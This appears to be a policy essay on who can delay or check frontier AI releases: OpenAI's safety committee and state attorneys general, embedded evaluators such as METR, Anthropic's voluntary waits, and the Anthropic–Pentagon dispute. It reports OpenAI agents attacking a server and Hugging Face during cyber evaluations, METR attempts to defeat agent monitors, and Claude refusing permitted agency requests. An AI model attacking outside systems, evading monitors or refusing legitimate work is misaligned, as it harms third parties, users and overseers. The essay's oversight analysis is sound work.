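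The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Under the California agreement, the company must provide the staff and other resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides if the company and the nonprofit disagree. If the committee is short of staff, the nonprofit is at least partly responsible, because it could have asked for more.

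OpenAI has not published the contract that creates the approval right or explained what counts as a "safety and security" decision. A release probably counts, but a decision to resume a risky internal test might not, even though the test could do damage before there is any release to halt.

### What the attorneys general can ask for

A state attorney general can oversee OpenAI because its parent is a charity. The attorney general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, represents the charity's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that operate or hold assets there.

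The attorneys general of Delaware and California had the most influence before they agreed to the restructuring. Delaware's Kathy Jennings began her review in October 2024 and finished just over a year later. OpenAI dropped its plan to remove the nonprofit from control of the business after she and California's Rob Bonta intervened. Jennings then made her approval conditional on promises about the Safety and Security Committee. The attorneys general used delay effectively, but only the corporate reorganization was delayed, and OpenAI could keep releasing models throughout.

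Since then they have mostly had notice rights.

| Event | What OpenAI owes |
|---|---|
| A change in who controls the company, in its mission or in the nonprofit's special voting shares | 21 days' written notice to both states |
| A move of either headquarters out of California | 21 days' written notice to California |
| A material change to the committee's authority | Advance notice to California, with no set length |
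| A significant change in corporate governance | Advance notice to Delaware |
| A material change to the committee's approval contract | A prompt copy for California |
| The release of a new model | Nothing |

The last row matters most for deployment. The agreements require OpenAI to give the attorneys general three weeks' notice before it agrees to a change of control, but they don't require any notice before it releases its most powerful model.

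The attorneys general might hear of one anyway. Senior executives must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every three months, or more often if needed, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must provide "timely information about its operations" for these meetings. Jennings's office also planned quarterly monitoring, according to Delaware Public Media (2025). But a rival could overtake a new model between two scheduled meetings, and neither official has a right to attend OpenAI's board meetings.

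The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control. If it sends notice at 6 p.m. on Friday 5 March 2027, the notice counts as filed on Monday 8 March because it arrived after 5 p.m., and the nonprofit cannot consent before 29 March. If the notice omits a material fact that OpenAI supplies only on 22 March, the earliest date becomes 12 April. California can hire experts to study the deal at the nonprofit's expense. However, the agreement does not require California's approval, so the nonprofit can go ahead when the period ends unless a court stops it.

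Disputes over the California agreement go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The attorney general would have a strong case if OpenAI released a model that the committee had ordered it to hold back, because the order and the release would both be easy to prove. Challenging a model that the committee had approved would be much harder, because California might have to show that directors had considered profits when they were supposed to consider only the mission, and the minutes would probably not record that. The model would stay on sale unless a judge ordered otherwise.

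California's promise not to object to the restructuring depends on OpenAI having disclosed all the material facts. If OpenAI hid any, the state could also try to reopen the whole arrangement. That would probably be too extreme a response to a dispute over one model, but the possibility gives OpenAI a reason to answer questions honestly.

Jennings told Delaware Public Media that she would "file a lawsuit if I have to". Not For Private Gain noted after the restructuring that Bonta had promised to keep "a close eye" on the company. A credible threat to sue may get results without a lawsuit, as it does in merger review. Both officials can also use their states' ordinary consumer protection laws, which do not depend on these agreements.

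### Who decided to pause in 2026?

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 seriously tested these arrangements. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had connected suspicious activity by its AI agents to a cyber evaluation on 27 June, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, days before the attack.

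None of this involved a public release, so it did not meet the stated condition for a joint review with Microsoft. The Safety and Security Committee oversees model development as well as deployment, and could have asked for the tests to stop if it had known about them. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee. After the attack, OpenAI said that the committee was overseeing the investigation.

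In August, OpenAI paused some training and testing of Astra, the model it was about to release, because Astra might have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. OpenAI appears to have been applying its own rules, possibly with the committee's encouragement. The two formal delays that Kolter testified about in May must have been earlier decisions.

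OpenAI paused more work after another incident in September. Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, after internal safety tests. There is no clear public evidence that the committee, Microsoft or either attorney general made OpenAI pause the work or shelve the model.

Of these bodies, the safety committee is the most likely to have played a part, since it had the authority to halt GPT-6.1 Astra and its questions had delayed earlier models. But management can cancel a release without anyone using a right to delay or challenge it. OpenAI had just found its agents attacking other organizations, so it had many reasons to stop, including the risk of lawsuits. Evaluators placed inside OpenAI might make it easier in future to tell whether management cancelled a release on its own or because someone used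 such a right.

Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use its first annual report on its mission, due around late October, to explain when and how the committee had delayed or halted models. The California attorney general can also ask about this at a quarterly meeting, though the agreement does not require the state to publish the answer.

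## Embedded evaluators and outside auditors

Nobody outside OpenAI could tell in September whether management or the safety committee had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Embedded evaluators work for an outside organization but sit in the developer's offices, with much the same access as its employees, so one at OpenAI might have known.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Altman said OpenAI would adopt the approach too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

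Anthropic has already published hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, takes this as an admission that a long report can still be incomplete. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators are supposed to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated safety practices. They would also report incidents and examine how the company trains its models.

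### Six people from METR

On 15 October, Anthropic announced the first team, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* says Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the six are doing.

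METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without permission. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories that it defined beforehand. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal the missing information.

Ten days before the announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It also said it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it had not worked with before, so METR's terms are better than a newcomer would get.

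| Tier | Evaluator reported in October | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | None reported | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third | METR | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, is also working with Anthropic. The two were still settling the terms in the autumn. By 30 November METR, SecureBio and Accenture all had "employee-like access", according to Johnson. Anthropic may have moved two of them to a higher level of access within six weeks, or the report may have failed to distinguish between the levels.

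OpenAI had not presented a plan for embedded evaluators by 19 October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. The company told Reuters that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

The publicly known terms do not give METR the power to delay a release. They also do not name anyone, such as a director or a regulator, to whom METR can appeal if Anthropic's managers dismiss a concern. The agreement might include an unannounced route for such appeals. Under the known terms, METR has less than a challenge right, because Anthropic does not have to respond to what METR publishes.

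Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The company admits the parallel isn't perfect. The most important difference is that a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to make changes, while METR's staff work for a nonprofit that can only publish a report.

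### What a bad report can do

An outside review can have an effect before the public sees it. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February risk report, covering the section on the dangers of automating AI research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report broadly as the second version described, and promised another review if further changes materially affected its opinion. Anthropic therefore had a reason to fix its argument, though correcting a report is much easier than postponing a product.

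Publication can also come too late to affect a launch. METR reviewed the February report on 8 May and two sections of the August report on 20 October and 5 November, according to METR's list of its work. Even if Anthropic finished each report on the last day of its month, the reviews came 50 to 69 days later. A leading model has typically lost its lead by then. The embedded team should be faster because it doesn't have to wait for a finished report, and METR also tests some models before release. But if a test goes badly, the developer can still launch on the planned date.

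A bad report could hurt Anthropic more if investors read it. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and the company was worth around $1.3 trillion by the end of the month, according to Scripps News. If a report made investors value the company 1% lower, they would lose $13 billion, which gives Anthropic a strong reason to fix a fault before METR describes it in public. But investors also dislike delays and might sell if Anthropic postponed a profitable model.

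Other overseers might make more use of a METR report than investors would. The EU's scientific panel, which has trouble getting facts about models, could base an alert on one. California's attorney general could raise a finding about OpenAI at a quarterly meeting. In Washington, a warning from Amazon's chief executive was enough to start the events that took Fable 5 offline. METR could therefore lead someone else to order a suspension, but it would have no say over how long it lasted or what would end it. A careful evaluator might hesitate to publish, because a modest finding could lead to a much harsher order than the evaluator thinks it deserves.

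### An accord without consequences

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The voluntary accord's measures include an independent evaluation by an outside auditor and a committee of the company's board. The Indian Express reported that its four safety measures fit on one page and that it does not explain how the reviews should work.

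A company that gets a bad finding can therefore still legally launch its model. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", so the company might have to explain itself to him. After the export order against Fable 5, no developer could be sure that an explanation would be enough. The board committee could stop a launch only if the company gave it that authority, as OpenAI has done with its safety committee.

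Illinois's SB 315 requires the developers it covers to have outside audits from 2028. That duty doesn't by itself oblige a developer to wait for a good result before launching. The effect of a bad audit on a launch depends on whether an official or a court can act on it, and how quickly. If the only consequence is a published report, the auditor puts the same kind of pressure on the developer as METR does. If the developer must correct any faults the audit finds before release, the auditor comes close to holding a suspensive right, and the law then needs a time limit and a way to challenge the auditor.

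An annual audit would come too late to affect most launches, but it could still show whether a developer had followed its own safety rules over the year. This is a useful check on companies that set their own waiting periods.

### Anthropic's two waits

Anthropic announced two such waits on 30 November, both voluntary: the six-week delay to training its next model and a 14-day wait before it uses newly trained models for AI research. In the essay announcing them, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

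According to Scripps News, Amodei described the six weeks as a proactive step and said no particular safety or security risk prompted it. Anthropic is using the time to move technical staff to safety and security work and to set up computing systems that better protect its models from theft. Amodei says Anthropic could wait longer if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

The 14-day wait is meant to guard against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build and improve their successors without human involvement. It restricts one kind of internal deployment and does not directly delay the public launch. Johnson described it as something Anthropic would "experiment with", which suggests the company has not committed to keeping it.

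Suppose a model finishes training on 1 March 2027. Under the announced rule, it may start helping with research on 15 March. On 5 March a rival releases a better model, and Anthropic's managers decide they cannot wait another ten days. They can change the rule and start that afternoon. If METR held a suspensive right for the same two weeks, the managers would first have to persuade METR to release the model early. Under either arrangement, the research could begin on 15 March even if the tests were unfinished, unless somebody extended the wait.

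METR can make Anthropic's promise a little more reliable. Because METR's staff work inside the company, they might notice that the research had started on 5 March and could say so publicly. Without them, outsiders would have to rely on Anthropic to report that it had broken its rule. But METR's report would come after the research had begun, and by then the new model might already have helped to design its successor.

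A self-imposed wait has advantages. Anthropic can act the same day on a vague suspicion, without evidence that would satisfy a judge. It can also stop training or internal use, which many overseers would not hear about in time. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. An overseer with power only over public releases could not have ordered that delay.

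A company's reasons to end a delay get stronger the longer it lasts. According to Johnson, Amodei suggested that Anthropic would not stand alone while competitors passed it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi grants that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing despite near-term disadvantages. He also considers the standard that Anthropic wants rivals to copy "woefully inadequate". A six-week delay is decent evidence that the company will give up some of its lead for safety, but weak evidence about what it would do in week 20, with a rival ahead and shareholders complaining.

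Amodei proposes a law that goes further, with mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organizations. He also suggests that CAISI, the government's testing centre, could decide when a training pause is warranted. A developer could not end such a pause on its own. CAISI would need a much larger budget to judge whether a pause should start, and an even larger one to check whether it could safely end.

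### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, launched in 2019, is a long-running experiment in outside oversight of a technology company's decisions about social media posts. Meta must comply when the Board orders it to leave up or take down a particular post. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, but Meta only has to reply to those recommendations within a deadline.

By July 2026 the Board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, according to *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026). By the Board's own count, Meta had adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part.

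That is a high rate for advice that Meta was free to reject, and it suggests that having to answer in public puts some pressure on the company. It probably overstates the Board's influence, though, because it counts partial changes the same as full ones, and Meta may have planned some of the changes anyway. It also doesn't separate minor recommendations from those that would have cost Meta a lot of money. The Board also has an interest in showing that its advice works.

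Meta's record of obeying the Board's binding decisions is even weaker evidence of whether a developer would obey an order to delay a model launch. Restoring one post costs Meta almost nothing, whereas holding back a frontier model can cost millions of dollars a day. Whether to release a model is also closer to a policy question, on which the Board can only advise.

Yoshino and Lemos, both members of the Board, urge AI companies to consider similar bodies. They have an interest in this, since the Board's standing would rise if others copied it. But they describe the Board as "far from perfect", and some of their suggestions would be sensible whoever made them. They want funding that the company cannot withdraw, fixed and staggered terms for members, and removal only for cause. They also want the company to be required to respond publicly to both binding decisions and advice.

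They contrast this with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. Directors appointed by the trust make up a majority of Anthropic's board, so the trust has more influence over the company than any embedded evaluator. However, its governing agreement is not public, and shareholders have powers to override it that few people understand. Trustees also serve one-year terms, so one who wanted to stop a launch might have only months left to do it.

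### Would an evaluator object?

Critics doubt that evaluators will say anything damaging about the companies that choose them. Tom's Hardware reports that some compare the problem to conflicts of interest in accounting and think only government regulation will be enough. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

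The concern is partly financial. Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together, so Accenture has a lot to lose if Faculty publishes a harsh report. METR takes no money from Anthropic or other AI companies and had raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August, so it could survive without any of them as a client.

METR still needs AI companies' permission to get access. When it investigated the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, the work grew from two planned days at OpenAI to six days over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. They edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and said they had not removed anything else important to their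 conclusions.

They also admitted that their judgement calls had been shaped by a worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents. This is the best evidence for the critics, because neither group was simply protecting a fee. An evaluator can sincerely believe that a gentler report today will give outsiders better access next year, and may be right. But readers cannot tell how much harsher the report would have been without that worry.

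However, criticism does not automatically end an evaluator's relationship with a company. METR published the results of three-week attempts to defeat the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic, in March, and OpenAI, in October. It reported novel vulnerabilities at both companies, and Anthropic gave it wider access a few months later. Still, a vulnerability that a company can patch is fairly comfortable to report. Nobody yet knows what would happen if METR wrote, in the week of a launch, that the model should not ship.

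Anthropic's tiers may make newer evaluators more cautious. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, and Anthropic must approve what SecureBio publishes. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after that review. A trial period is reasonable, but it means SecureBio is judging a company that is also judging it.

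More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter calling for evaluators to control their own findings and have broad access and protection from retaliation. METR also wants private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and access limits. These conditions would make it harder for a company to suppress a finding, but would do less to stop an evaluator from softening one voluntarily.

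Guaranteed access would protect METR's independence more than the irrevocable funding suggested by the Oversight Board members, since METR depends on the companies for access but doesn't take their money. A contract could guarantee the evaluator's access for, say, three years, and let the developer end it early only for a proven breach of confidentiality. Somebody other than the developer could also choose the evaluator. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers, who must refer an imminent danger to the government within 72 hours, would partly address this dependence, though the developer would still hire them.

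None of this gives the evaluator a right to delay a launch. *Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal, describes one way to add it. Several developers would let a single auditor test their models and agree in advance to pause if any model failed a set of tests. They would resume only after meeting certain safety thresholds. The auditor would only have to report the result truthfully, not demand a pause, and no developer would have to stop alone. Developers would then put pressure on the choice of tests instead, because they would want tests that their models could pass.

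## Anthropic, the Pentagon and a supplier's say over use

Evaluators, auditors and regulators check developers, but a developer can also try to check its customers. In early 2026, Anthropic insisted on keeping two limits on how the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, could use Claude. The Pentagon replied that a supplier should not restrict lawful military uses, and banned Anthropic from its supply chain.

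### Two limits and a Friday deadline

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out these facts, which neither side disputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

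In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. For three months, Amodei exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. that Friday to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. Lin later pointed out that Hegseth was treating Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

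Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he also noted that Anthropic had been the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks, so it was not avoiding military work.

The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March, three months before the separate export order against Fable 5.

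According to WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Those were the two uses Anthropic prohibited, so the two sides were arguing mostly about who should have the final say.

### A veto over what?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The two limits permanently ruled out certain uses of Claude, but they didn't give Anthropic a veto over military operations, because the Pentagon could still carry out an operation with another company's model or with none. Hegseth himself had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from.

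Michael made a more serious charge on 2 March, when he wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained in a court declaration that he was referring to a meeting on 4 December, at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. Lin described this as an offer to relax the policy and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other operational role.

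Both descriptions could be fair. Allowing exceptions by phone is more generous than allowing none, but it would leave an Anthropic executive to approve or refuse a use during an operation. If the unit had no other tool ready, a refusal or an unanswered call could work as a veto.

Anthropic could not have switched Claude off in the middle of a battle. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on Pentagon systems, and the model does not change by itself. The remaining risk is that Claude refuses a request because of how Anthropic trained it. This happened in 2025 with the commercial version at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it.

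Anthropic also could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so it could not directly check whether the Pentagon respected the limits. Bloomberg asked Amodei whether US forces had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and he said he did not know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

### Two bans, two courts

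The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. The first, section 3252, applies when "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader, covering "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

In California, Lin blocked the ban under section 3252 in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had stretched the law to cover a company that was not a saboteur. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Lin found this hard to reconcile with his claim that Anthropic was hostile. She also stressed that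 the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

In April, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, rejected Anthropic's request to suspend the ban under the 2018 Act. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military procurement during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September, the court upheld the ban by two votes to one.

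The majority held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the Act does not require a bad motive (National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). They had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this Act required malicious intent too.

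The evidence of a threat was fairly thin. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment, and the majority relied on the company's control over training and its theoretical ability to push updates (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026)). The court also cited Claude's refusals at one agency and Anthropic's assertion that a potential operation would violate its terms (Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026)). If that assertion is the incident Lin examined, it was an unnamed executive's remark to a software vendor, and Amodei had since told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

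The ruling could reach well beyond Anthropic, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Anthropic made a similar point in its 13 October request for a rehearing, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of early December, the court does not appear to have decided whether to rehear the case.

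Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems, and contractors can't use it in their Pentagon work, though other federal agencies still can. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions are much wider than the two Anthropic was defending in February, and it isn't clear which terms he meant.

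### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. It has published several clauses but not the whole contract.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. But the published contract language starts by allowing use for "all lawful purposes", essentially the demand that Anthropic had refused. The clause on autonomous weapons applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the limit might shrink if the Pentagon changed its policy. OpenAI says later changes would not matter because the contract refers to these laws and policies as they exist today. The published wording gives a date for one directive on autonomous weapons but does not expressly tie the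 contract to the current versions of the other laws and policies.

After criticism, OpenAI added a clause on 2 March under which its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The clause also covers personal data that the government buys from companies. But it rules out only intentional use, and one of Anthropic's worries was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

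The Pentagon's intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, would need a separate contract modification before they could use OpenAI's services, according to Fortune (2026). On paper, this is OpenAI's strongest right, because it could decline to sign. But The Intercept (2026) pointed out that outsiders could not tell whether this exclusion was in the binding text. OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, told one critic that she did not agree she was "obligated to share contract language with you".

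OpenAI relies on its own safeguards as well as the contract. It runs the models in the cloud, controls the safety software around them and can update the classifiers that look for prohibited uses. It does not install models on devices in the field, such as drones, and argues that this makes fully autonomous weapons impossible under the agreement.

It is less clear what OpenAI's staff can see. The company says engineers and safety researchers with security clearances are "in the loop", and that it can independently verify whether the Pentagon respects the red lines. It does not say whether these staff can read individual prompts or only receive alerts. Contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit allow OpenAI's engineers to work at combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations. The documents also include a "System Oversight" section, but the government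 blacked out all of it.

OpenAI says that, as with any contract, "we could terminate it" if the Pentagon broke the terms. The published clauses do not specify who decides whether there has been a breach, how much notice OpenAI must give, or whether the service continues during a dispute.

One of the released documents described OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates" for national security work. OpenAI says it rejected this wording and that the final contract does not contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version but later withdrew that confirmation, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). Even if the document was a draft, it suggests that the Pentagon would have preferred less interference from the model itself.

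OpenAI probably has more practical power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had, since it runs the safety software and can change it while the military is using the model. If the Pentagon's main fear was a supplier interfering during a mission, the OpenAI agreement doesn't obviously remove that fear. The redacted section might restrict what OpenAI can do, or the Pentagon might trust OpenAI more.

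### Between no say and a veto

Both supply-chain laws allowed a ban only if "less intrusive measures" were not reasonably available. Lin found nothing in the record about which alternatives the Pentagon had considered, though the D.C. Circuit accepted the finding that none were reasonably available. But a contract could give a supplier several rights that fall short of a veto.

| Supplier's right | How it works | Anthropic | OpenAI |
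|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The customer announces a new kind of use beforehand | None known | No general right published |
| Consultation | The supplier comments and the customer decides | Talks over the contract, but no known right afterwards | A planned working group, plus cleared staff |
| Reasons | The customer must answer an objection in writing | None known | None published |
| Pause | A new use waits while a senior official reviews it | None known | None published |
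| Arbitration | An independent person decides whether a use breaks the contract | None known | None published |
| Termination with a transition | The supplier leaves, but service continues for a fixed time | Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon switch, and the Pentagon set a six-month phase-out | Termination for breach, with no published transition |

As far as is publicly known, neither side in either negotiation offered a duty to give reasons, a pause or arbitration. The working group would bring together several AI developers, cloud companies and officials to discuss new capabilities and privacy, which is weaker than asking OpenAI about a particular use. The original 2025 contracts allowed the Pentagon to brief all four of its AI suppliers on missions and threats, but apparently did not require it to announce each new use.

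### Who decides what is lawful?

The Pentagon's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can remove Amodei. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the California ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander cannot stop to debate whether a search through phone records counts as "mass surveillance" under a company's policy. Even Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a critic of the military's use of AI, told The Intercept that it was worrying for companies to make decisions in warfare that are ultimately the state's responsibility.

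This is a good reason for the Pentagon to refuse Anthropic's terms and buy from somebody else, but a much weaker reason to punish Anthropic for offering them. The argument would be stronger if every leading developer imposed the same limits, because companies would then collectively be setting military policy.

Notice, consultation and written reasons would leave the decision with officials. They would take some staff time and require the Pentagon to tell a few cleared employees about its plans. For urgent operations, the Pentagon could give notice afterwards.

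If a contract includes a transition period that requires the supplier to keep the service running for six months after giving notice, no unit suddenly loses its tools during a mission. The supplier, however, may have to tolerate a use it considers a breach for all of that time. The Pentagon accepted a similar compromise when it kept using a product it called an unacceptable risk. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by The Intercept, US Central Command used Claude in its bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, despite Hegseth's ban.

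A transition clause would probably be more useful in a contract with OpenAI than in one with Anthropic. Claude was already on the Pentagon's systems and Anthropic could not remove it, whereas OpenAI could stop running a model hosted in its own cloud.

### What a developer knows

Anthropic's case for the limit on autonomous weapons rests largely on reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that, judging by its behaviour in training and tests, Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare dependably. A developer has usually seen its model fail in more ways than a customer has. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each version of Claude before using it, on tasks that resemble real missions and without Anthropic's supervision. Each side therefore lacks some of the evidence, and a right to notice and consultation would help them combine it.

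Anthropic's case for the surveillance limit was only partly about errors. It also argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". That is a view about what the law should be, and a developer has no special authority on that question. Anthropic's better argument is that a company may choose what it sells. To exercise that choice, a company needs a limit agreed before signing or a way to leave the contract, and a right to be consulted would not be enough.

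A short pause could help when a developer has evidence that a new use is dangerous. Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027, the Pentagon tells a supplier that it wants to use a model to pick targets for drones. Until then, it has used the model only to summarize reports. The supplier has until Friday to object, and on Thursday it sends test results in which the model mistakes ambulances for army trucks. The Pentagon must then hold off on the new use while a deputy secretary reviews the evidence. If the deputy secretary has not replied in writing by 11 March, the Pentagon may go ahead.

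The pause would delay a new use by at most ten days and would never interrupt a use already under way. The defence secretary could skip it in an emergency but would have to give written reasons afterwards. Officials would still make the decision, but they would first have to read the test results. Defining a new use is harder, because the Pentagon could describe target selection as another way of summarizing reports. To catch that, the supplier would need to see how the military used its model, and each extra person who can read the logs increases the risk of a leak.

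Independent arbitration would suit a dispute over what the contract means, such as whether a particular search was "domestic surveillance". A retired judge with a security clearance could hear the evidence in private. Arbitration would probably take months, and it would expose military secrets to another outsider. If the military had to stop the disputed use during that time, the supplier would have something close to a veto. If the use continued, the arbitrator could award damages or let the supplier leave early, but could not undo the surveillance.

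All of these rights would be in the contract, so the supplier could use them without changing the model. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 Act, that might make them safer for a supplier than training the model to refuse. But the court also counted Anthropic's reported objection to an operation as evidence of risk. While that ruling stands, a supplier with a right to object could reasonably fear that objecting would help the Pentagon justify a ban.
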